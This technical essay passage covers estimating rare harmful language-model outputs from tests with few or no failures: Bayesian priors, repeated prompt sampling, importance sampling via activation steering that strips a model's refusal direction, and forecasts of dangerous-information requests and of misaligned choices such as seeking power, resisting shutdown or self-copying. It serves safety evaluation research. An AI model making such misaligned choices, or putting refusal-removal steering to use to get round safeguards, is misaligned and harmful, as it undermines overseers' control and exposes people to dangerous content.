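$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Littlewood and Strigini apply this formula to development methods. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of not being reliable enough.

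The Jeffreys prior for a proportion is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Statisticians like it because their conclusions are the same whether they work with the rate, its logarithm or some other scale. After $n$ clean trials, it gives an estimate of $0.5/(n+1)$, about half the estimate from the uniform prior. For 1,000 clean trials, the estimate is 1 in 2,002 under the Jeffreys prior and 1 in 1,002 under the uniform prior. After those trials, the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.19% under the Jeffreys prior, or below 0.30% under the uniform prior.

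Both priors rule out one conclusion from the start. They give no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so no number of clean trials can lead the analyst to believe that the behaviour is impossible. To allow for that, the prior needs a lump of probability, $\theta$, at zero. If $M$ is the average chance of a clean test over the rates above zero, weighted by the prior, then after the test

$$P(\text{rate is zero}) = \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)M}.$$

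For a uniform spread over the other rates, $M$ is $1/(n+1)$.

| Prior | Probability of a zero rate before the test | After 1,000 clean trials | Chance that the next trial fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,002 |
| Jeffreys | 0 | 0 | 1 in 2,002 |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 50% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,004,004 |
| A tenth on zero, the rest uniform | 10% | 99.1% | 1 in 112,000 |
| Half on zero, half on a rate of 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 52.5% | 1 in 21,000 |

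With half the prior on zero and half spread uniformly over all rates, 1,000 clean trials make the analyst almost certain that the behaviour never occurs. This is because the uniform half puts 99.9% of its weight on rates above 1 in 1,000, and the test would probably have exposed most of those. In the last row, the only alternative to zero is a rate of 1 in 10,000, and the same test barely changes the analyst's belief. A zero count therefore supports the conclusion that the behaviour never occurs only if the analyst has grounds for thinking that the behaviour, if possible, would be common enough to show up.

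To justify the lump at zero, the analyst needs a reason why the behaviour cannot occur. The clean trials cannot justify it, because the analyst would then be counting them twice. In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good software practice provides this kind of evidence. Removing bugs, or proving that there are none, makes it more likely that the program is perfect, but is not evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. Proofs are not conclusive, because they can contain mistakes and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

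Confidence that a component is perfect can be very useful. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* deals with systems in which a complex main program has a simple backup that may be perfect. If the main program fails once in 10,000 uses and the assessor is 99% sure that the backup is perfect, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million, provided the two judgements are independent.

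Giving some prior probability to a death rate of exactly zero makes little sense for driverless cars, because other drivers can always run into them. A prior like this is also hard to justify for most of what a language model might write, since the model picks each word at random from many possibilities and rarely gives an unwanted answer a probability of exactly zero. It is easier to justify when the model lacks a tool the behaviour requires or its network connection is blocked.

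### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may be able to justify a prior probability that the failure rate is zero but not know how to spread the rest of the prior over other rates. Bishop and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation, and Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have applied it to driverless cars. The assessor states one belief, such as "there is a 50% chance that the rate is zero", then considers every prior consistent with it and reports the most pessimistic result.

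To make the next trial as likely as possible to fail, the worst prior puts all the remaining belief on one rate, $q$. After $n$ clean trials the chance of failure is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,q\,(1-q)^n}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-q)^n},$$

and the assessor looks for the $q$ that makes this largest. A high $q$ does little damage because the clean test has almost ruled it out, and a very low $q$ does little because failures would be so rare. With $\theta = 0.5$ and 1,000 clean trials, the worst $q$ is about 1 in 780, and the chance that the next trial fails is at most 1 in 3,600. The prior in the table with the same lump at zero gave 1 in a million, so most of that reassurance came from the uniform half, which nobody had defended.

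Under the conservative approach, the guaranteed probability that the behaviour is truly absent stays at 50% however long the test runs, because the other 50% might be on a rate too low for the test to detect. But the forecast does improve, with at least an 83% chance of another 1,000 clean trials, compared with about 50% under the uniform prior. The chance of a clean record never falls below 50%, however many trials follow.

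The claim an assessor defends need not involve a failure rate of zero. Suppose an assessor claims only to be 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Before any testing, the remaining 10% of the probability could fall on a system that always fails, so the worst estimate consistent with this claim is about 1 in 10. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the worst estimate is about 1 in 7,200.

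Critics of Bayesian methods object that the prior can already contain the conclusion, and Littlewood and Strigini give a stark example. An assessor wants to conclude, from 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without one. One prior that allows this conclusion already puts the chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test adds only about four percentage points. According to the 2011 article, some safety engineers refuse to assign probabilities to design faults at all and think that doing so tempts people to delude themselves.

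Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. Someone who approves the system after 1,000 hours is relying on an opinion, and a stated prior lets others see that opinion and argue with it. They count it as a benefit if the calculation shows few grounds for confidence. They also point out that classical and Bayesian methods usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong.

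The reply is convincing about openness, but it doesn't specify what value of $\theta$ an assessor should use. Conservative inference reduces the dispute to the choice of that value but doesn't settle it. One way to settle it would be to record how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting this evidence.

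## Prompts that gave no harmful answer in a few tries

A language model usually picks its words at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. A prompt that the model refused three times may still produce a harmful answer on the fiftieth try. Flight software, by contrast, normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input in the same state.

The elicitation probability $q$ of a prompt is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. The probability that none of $m$ independent answers shows it is therefore $(1-q)^m$.

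| Elicitation probability | Chance that 3 tries are clean | Chance that 50 are clean | Chance that 10,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.5% | about 0 |
| 2% | 94% | 36% | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 95% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99.5% | 37% |

If a prompt gives no harmful answer in three tries, the 95% upper bound on its probability of giving one on any single try is 63%. The bound falls to 5.8% after 50 tries with no harmful answer and to 0.03% after 10,000.

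### A hundred tries at each prompt

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026), Broadwater measured how much safety test results change when the tester repeats each prompt. Broadwater gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that sorts harmful requests by the risks named in regulations and company policies.

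The short version of the test collected three answers to each prompt at temperature zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. For 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers failed. Even the worst model, which failed in about 32% of its answers, had no failures on roughly two-thirds of the prompts.

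Broadwater then repeated the prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Many prompts that had passed the short test occasionally failed, and for some, the model alternated between refusing and complying. Failure rates differed by up to a factor of two between models with similar scores on the short test.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026), a related paper, gives more detail on the method. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled every answer, and any label other than "safe and coherent" counted as a failure. Failures therefore include nonsense, as well as answers that steer a harmful request towards something harmless without explicitly refusing it.

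The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. The February paper reports results for about 90 prompts, with 100 answers to each at temperature zero. Gemma failed in 19.5% of its answers, but only 5.4% of its answers were harmful. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 7.8% and 1.3%. Most of Gemma's failures were missing refusals, while most of GPT-OSS's were nonsense.

Both papers report that the estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That is enough for failures as common as these, but a prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 95% chance of showing no failures in 50 tries, in which case its estimated rate would settle at zero.

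More tries cost little when prompts are short. Broadwater puts the cost of testing one model on 225 prompts at 6 cents with three answers per prompt and 95 cents with 50.

### Counting prompts or counting answers

Testers who sample several answers to each prompt can count either prompts or answers as trials. A developer can use the share of answers that are harmful to estimate how many harmful answers to expect in a million answers to similar prompts. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer shows how widespread the problem is, but it tends to rise with more tries, so it means little unless the testers also report the number of tries per prompt.

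Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 is an early example. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, and the evaluation flagged four prompts (1.2%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.8%). If one bad answer was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were bad (0.24% to 1.2%).

The other 324 prompts each gave no harmful answer in five tries, which is weak evidence about any one of them. Five clean answers give an upper bound of 45% on a prompt's elicitation probability, and a prompt that elicits a harmful answer 10% of the time would still give five clean answers 59% of the time. Of ten such prompts, about four would be flagged and six would pass. The result is therefore compatible with six of the 324 prompts being just as bad as the four that were flagged.

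*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that a harm rate always depends on the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method, as well as on the model. The preprint lists the trial unit next to each procedure it compares, and developers could easily do the same in their reports.

### What a repeated answer is worth

Ten answers to one prompt usually tell testers less about a model than single answers to ten prompts. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they measure the loss with the design effect:

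$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. The correlation is zero if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the total number of answers by $D$ gives the number of independent answers that would estimate the average rate equally well. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 1,640 answers in the Claude 2 test would be equivalent to 547 independent answers.

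The correlation arises because prompts differ. If $\mu$ is the average elicitation probability over all prompts, and each answer is a fresh draw at its own prompt's $q$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

To calculate the chance of a clean test, testers also need the shape of the distribution of $q$. The beta-binomial model assumes a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its average is $\mu = a/(a+b)$, the correlation is $\rho = 1/(a+b+1)$, and the chance that a randomly chosen prompt gives $m$ clean answers is

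$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}.$$

Two figures from the April paper are enough to fit this model. Broadwater reports that 14.4% of answers failed in the short test and that 81.7% of pairs had no failure in three tries. If every pair had the same 14.4% failure rate, only 63% would have passed all three. If a pair's three answers always had the same result, 85.6% would have passed. The reported 81.7% is close to this second figure, and the fitted correlation is about 0.8.

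With a correlation that high, three answers to a prompt count as about 1.2 independent ones, and 100 answers count as about 1.3. The effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, however many times the prompt is repeated. A correlation this high is unsurprising at temperature zero, where a model should give nearly the same answer each time. Repeats are still useful for showing how often a particular prompt fails.

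The fitted model also predicts that about 71% of pairs would still have produced no harmful answer after 100 tries, so roughly one in eight of the pairs that passed three tries would fail within 100. This prediction is fragile because it depends on how many prompts are very unlikely to elicit a harmful answer on any one try, and three tries give almost no information about such prompts.

Testers cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test with no failures, because all the answers agree whatever the correlation is. They have to use a value from an earlier model or from a similar test that had failures. If they have neither, the cautious choice is to set $\rho = 1$ and count prompts rather than answers.

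### Two ways to spend 3,000 answers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test prompts. Ten of them each produce a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the other 990 never do. The developer can collect at most 3,000 answers in total.

If the developer tries every prompt three times, the ten bad prompts receive 30 tries in total, and the chance that none of those tries gives a harmful answer is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If the developer instead picks 100 prompts at random and tries each 30 times, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is about 36%. This includes a chance of about 35% that the sample contains no bad prompts, plus a small chance that it contains some but they give no harmful answer in 30 tries each.

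Both plans produce three harmful answers on average. Under the second plan, the harmful answers tend to come from a single bad prompt, and more than a third of the time there are none.

In this example, the average elicitation probability is 0.1% and the correlation is about 0.1. The table compares the true chance of a clean test with the estimates from three shortcuts.

| Calculation | 3 tries on 1,000 prompts | 30 tries on 100 prompts |
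|---|---|---|
| True chance of a clean test | 4% | 36% |
| All 3,000 answers treated as independent | 5% | 5% |
| Design effect | 8% | 46% |
| Beta-binomial | 7% | 26% |

Treating the answers as independent causes little error in the first plan but a large error in the second. The design effect and the beta-binomial model come much closer to the true chance in the second plan but do slightly worse than assuming independence in the first. Neither is accurate. The design effect adjusts the precision of an average, which is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no harmful answers. The beta-binomial model assumes that the elicitation probabilities follow a smooth distribution, but in the example each is either zero or 10%.

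Three tries on every prompt will probably show that the model sometimes gives harmful answers, but will miss most of the prompts that cause them. Each of the ten bad prompts has only a 27% chance of producing a harmful answer in three tries, so about seven will produce none. A developer who wants to find all the bad prompts should start with a few tries on every prompt, then collect more answers to prompts similar to the ones that produced harmful answers.

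### Sampling from an altered model

Repetition becomes expensive when a prompt fails less than once in several thousand answers. Importance sampling can reduce the cost. The testers draw answers from an altered version of the model in which the behaviour is common, then correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of the answer under the real model}}{\text{probability of the answer under the altered model}}.$$

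Adding up the weights of the harmful answers and dividing by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones, gives an unbiased estimate of the real model's elicitation probability.

Suppose the real model can give only two harmful answers, A and B, to a prompt, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. The testers draw 500 answers from the altered model.

| Answer | Probability under the real model | Probability under the altered model | Weight | Expected number in 500 | Sum of weights |
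|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 200 | 0.04 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 25 | 0.01 |
| Harmless answers | 0.9999 | 0.55 | not needed | 275 | 0 |

The altered model gives answer A 5,000 times too often, so each A gets a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate.

The standard error of this estimate is about 5% of its value. Testers would need roughly 3.6 million answers from the real model to match that precision. If they drew only 500, they would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

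Savings are much smaller in practice. A harmful answer is a long text that can be worded in many ways, and each wording has its own weight. A few answers with large weights can dominate the total, which makes the estimate less precise.

### Ten thousand answers to 313 requests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested importance sampling on five small models with public weights. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, with no attacks added, and a grading model supplied with the benchmark.

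They began with ordinary sampling. For each request, they generated one answer in which the model always chose its most likely word, then 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
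| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on the number of tries. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests when each was tried about 1,000 times.

Grading errors could inflate the right-hand column. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of safe requests would appear to fail at least once in 10,000 tries. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the grader was more accurate than that. Even if every flag against this model were false, the error rate would be about 2 in 100,000, which would explain only 18 percentage points of any other model's result. This assumes that the grader was equally accurate on all five models, which nobody has checked.

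Angell and colleagues built the altered models with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state as it generates text. They recorded each model's average state on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it from the model's state makes the model more likely to comply.

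A model that complies too readily is a poor source of answers, because the real model may be very unlikely to produce the same wording. Angell and colleagues therefore tuned how strongly to remove the refusal component and added two ways to keep the altered model close to the real one. They could blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the altered model write the opening and the real model write the rest. After the switch, each word's two probabilities are equal, so it cancels out of the weight. They chose each model's settings on a tenth of the requests and used them for all 313.

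With 1,000 answers per request from the altered model, most estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

They also tried the method on two milder faults, inventing facts and agreeing too readily with the user. For each fault, they gave two of the models 20 ordinary questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with excessive agreement, the rarer fault.

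For studying zero counts, the main weakness is that the check of the estimates left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no harmful one. For Olmo-3-7B, that removes more than four-fifths of the requests. The comparison therefore shows that importance sampling works on requests where ordinary sampling had already found a harmful answer, but doesn't test how well it works on the rest.

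Leaving out the zeros also distorts the comparison between ordinary sampling and importance sampling at low rates. A request with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries. If it does, the ordinary estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high, and a correct estimate from importance sampling will look too low. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their ordinary estimates are unreliable for very rare answers. Some of the importance sampling estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low for ordinary sampling to confirm.

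The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request about demeaning another person, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 14% with the worst rewording.

Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference, so the paper also checked a subset of 100 requests with ordinary sampling. In 100 tries each, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to 17% of the requests in their original wording and to 64% in the worst rewording. Even a very low probability of a harmful answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the same request in other words. The paper also predicts the worst result on unseen prompts, which is also the aim of Anthropic's forecasts from test prompts that had not failed.

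Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models, although the developers can. The experiments covered only single messages to models that do not reason before answering. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but did not test them. Longer outputs would probably be harder, because an answer's importance weight is a product over all its words, so the weights vary more as answers get longer.

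### Harmful answers that the altered model never gives

The estimate is unbiased only if the altered model can give every harmful answer that the real model can give. If the real model in the worked example could also give a third harmful answer, C, with probability 1 in 10,000, the true rate would be 2 in 10,000. But if the altered model never gives C, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 however many answers the testers draw. The standard error also stays small, so the testers cannot tell from the results that the estimate is too low. If C were the only harmful answer, the estimate would be zero.

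This could easily happen with a model altered to refuse less. The real model might sometimes begin with a refusal and then give the information anyway. The altered model would seldom begin with a refusal, so the testers would rarely see this failure.

In practice, the altered model probably gives C very rarely rather than never. Suppose it gives C once in a million answers. The weight of C is then 100, and a sample of 500 answers has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing it. The estimate is about half the true rate if C is missing, but jumps to about 20%, a thousand times too high, if C appears once. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every test gives too low a result, as with ordinary sampling of a rare behaviour.

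Angell and colleagues blend in the real model's word probabilities, which ensures that every possible answer has a probability above zero. This may be of little practical use for long answers. If the real model has a weight of one tenth in the blend, a 100-word answer could still get as little as $0.1^{100}$ of its real probability.

Drawing some whole answers from the real model is safer. If a tenth of the sample comes from the real model and the testers calculate the weights for the combined source, no weight can exceed ten. That prevents the jump to 20%, but C will still be missing from most samples. The best protection is probably to build several altered models by different methods and check whether they produce the same kinds of harmful answer.

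### Other estimates of rare answers

Much of this research builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which estimated how often a randomly drawn input would lead a model to a chosen output, with no randomness in the model's own choice of words.

Testers can also estimate the rate without weights. They measure it in a series of models between the altered one and the real one, then extend the trend to the real one. This estimate is reliable only if the trend continues where harmful answers are too rare to count.

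Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful answers word by word and add up the exact probabilities of those they find, which gives a lower bound on the true rate. For one request to a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which was consistent with any rate up to 4.9%. The search proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million. The model could therefore give a harmful answer, and the count of zero was a sampling zero.

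*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that varies the prompt and needs only the text of the answers. It moves in steps towards prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive output and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. The prompts are artificial, so the result does not estimate how often such output occurs in real use.

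## Anthropic's forecasts from test prompts that had not failed

Repeating a prompt shows how likely it is to produce a harmful answer, but users will send a released model many prompts that its developer never tried. The worst of these will probably produce harmful answers much more often than any prompt in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, proposed a method for forecasting how often. The method starts with a small evaluation in which no prompt has failed and predicts the results for a set of prompts up to 1,000 times larger.

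Jones and colleagues replace each pass with the prompt's elicitation probability, because 1,000 identical passes give no basis for a forecast. Two prompts that both passed might have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. The spacing of the highest probabilities indicates how quickly the maximum rises as the set of prompts grows.

### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose users will send $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$. The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%, so it counts only prompts that routinely produce the behaviour.

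The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every prompt once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i).$$

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer across all prompts can be high even when the highest probability for any single prompt and the share of prompts above a threshold are both low. If a million prompts each have a 1 in a million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%, although no prompt comes near a threshold of 50%.

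All three measures depend heavily on the most dangerous prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the level of elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$, but $Q(100{,}000)$ has to be extrapolated. Jones and colleagues use $Q(n)$ as their forecast of the worst-query risk among $n$ prompts.

### A straight line through the ten highest scores

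The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their highest values follow the Gumbel family.

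They first convert each elicitation probability to a score,

$$s = -\ln(-\ln q).$$

The score rises with the probability and has no upper limit, so extending a trend in the scores cannot give a probability above 100%.

Let $S(s)$ be the share of prompts that score above $s$, which statisticians call the survival probability. For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, it is

$$S(s) = 1-\exp\left(-e^{-(s-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(s-\mu)/\beta}$$

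when $s$ is high. Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

$$\ln S(s) = as+b,$$

with $a=-1/\beta$ and $b=\mu/\beta$. The slope $a$ is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.

Jones and colleagues find $a$ and $b$ by fitting a least-squares line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They do not state what survival probability they assign to each score, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from a published graph that the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores gets $i/(m+1)$.

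One prompt in $n$ exceeds the score $s_n$, so $S(s_n)=1/n$. Substituting this into the line gives $-\ln n = as_n+b$, and therefore

$$s_n = -\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{-s_n} = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}.$$

Since $a$ is negative, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

The corresponding formula in Jones and colleagues has $\ln n-b$, which does not follow from the line before it. It should have $\ln n+b$, and Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct sign. The error is probably only a misprint, since forecasts made with the wrong sign would have been absurd.

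Jones and colleagues base their expectation of a Gumbel distribution on an analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in the amount of computing used. They suggest that picking the worst of more and more prompts resembles a longer search of the same kind. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that even normally distributed scores, which are in the Gumbel family's domain of attraction, can bend away from the line at the scores that matter.

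### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

Suppose the highest elicitation probability, $q$, is 1 in 10,000 among 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 prompts. Then $-\ln q$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.75. If the trend continues, each further tenfold increase will multiply it by 0.75 again.

| Number of prompts | $-\ln q$ for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
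|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 29% |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time. The fitted line has $a$ of about $-8.0$ and $b$ of about $-22.4$. The misprinted formula would give 98.6%.

A single evaluation of 1,000 prompts can supply every point in the trend, because its ten highest scores span a tenfold range of rarity. About one prompt in 100 exceeds the tenth-highest score, and about one in 1,000 exceeds the highest. The forecast extends the trend by two more tenfold steps.

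The same line gives the other two measures. About one prompt in 6.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. If the line held for all prompts, not only the most dangerous ones, the average elicitation probability would be about 8 in a million, and 100,000 answers to different prompts would have a 54% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

An ordinary test, with one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, would probably have missed all this, because 99% of the time it would produce no harmful answers. The 95% upper bound would then be about 300 harmful answers in 100,000, whereas the forecast is fewer than one. The forecast is far more precise, but it relies on the assumption that the line continues.

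The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts also varies by chance. Even if the line were exactly right, the highest among 100,000 prompts would be below 1.2% or above 6.8% about one time in ten.

### Forecasts of dangerous information

The main experiment concerned requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each of 19 questions, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts designed to obtain the answer. Jones and colleagues removed prompts that already contained a key word from the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024.

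Anthropic's researchers divided the prompts at random into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and large "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared the forecast from each small set with the result in a large one. As a baseline, they also made log-normal forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. The table gives such averages as factors and includes one result from the second experiment, on misaligned choices.

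| What was forecast | Typical error, line through ten highest scores | Typical error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | factor of 11 | factor of 12,500 |

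An error of a factor of 47 is less serious than it sounds, because many of the probabilities were tiny. For example, a forecast of $10^{-28}$ when the true probability is $10^{-30}$ is wrong by a factor of 100 but has no practical consequence. The forecast and actual probabilities differed by an average of less than two percentage points for both methods.

The average error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved. Across all the settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure of 86%, which applies to forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

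The forecast of worst-query risk was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A low forecast could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would be too low half the time. But even if they had known $Q(n)$ exactly, the worst of $n$ prompts would have exceeded it about 63% of the time, so their forecasts were more cautious than the comparison with 50% suggests.

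Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this upward bias to how the line is fitted. The method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but the true share, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is closer to one in 1,800. The method therefore underestimates how rare the top score is, which makes the forecast rise too fast. The excess grows as the forecast extrapolates further, a pattern Jones and colleagues also noticed in their own results.

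### One sentence as a stand-in for harm

Most of these results measure the probability of specific wording, not how often a model gives dangerous information. For worst-query and aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would answer with one particular sentence they had written. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it. Both take little compute, because a developer can calculate them from the model's word probabilities without sampling any answers. But a model can give the same information in many other words, and the probability of one sentence doesn't include those answers.

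Angell and colleagues make this criticism, which Jones and colleagues had anticipated with a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and measured the share that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 of the prompts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The simpler assumption that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the evaluation was off by a factor of three.

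In some cases, no evaluation prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment prompt did. The forecast was above 50% in 75% of these cases. The paper doesn't report how often the forecast crossed 50% when no deployment prompt did, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

Sampling also brings back the problem of zero counts. A prompt with no harmful answers in 100 tries has an estimated probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, which cannot be used to fit a line. When fewer than ten prompts had produced a harmful answer, Jones and colleagues raised the number of tries to 500. The method can therefore forecast from an evaluation with no harmful answers only if the developer can calculate the probabilities directly. Otherwise, the developer has to keep sampling until ten prompts have each failed at least once, or use an estimate that needs less computation, such as importance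 sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes its own probability estimates as another possible input to the forecasts.

Angell and colleagues also tried forecasting across prompts, using their estimates for 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst result among the other 70%. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the predicted chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

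$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

The predictions were accurate and needed no assumption about the shape of the tail. But they were much easier to make, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both. The formula cannot extrapolate beyond the evaluation, because for any $\tau$ above the highest probability in the test, $F(\tau)=1$ and the predicted risk is zero, however many prompts users send.

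### Forecasts of misaligned choices

The second experiment used ordinary system prompts instead of attempts to obtain dangerous information. A system prompt is a standing instruction that developers often use to set a model's role and tone, and some might make the model behave badly. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as medicine and sales. They then asked the same model 107 two-choice questions under these prompts. One option in each question was misaligned, meaning that the model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. A system prompt's elicitation probability was the probability that the model picked the misaligned option.

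For individual questions, forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. The forecasts were too low 24% of the time, compared with about 90% for the baseline.

The advantage was much smaller when no system prompt in the evaluation had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, which is when a developer would need a forecast. In these cases the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions at a time, the baseline did slightly better, with an average error of 6 points compared with 7 for the forecasts. They also caution that choices between two prepared options may not reflect what a model does when it writes freely.

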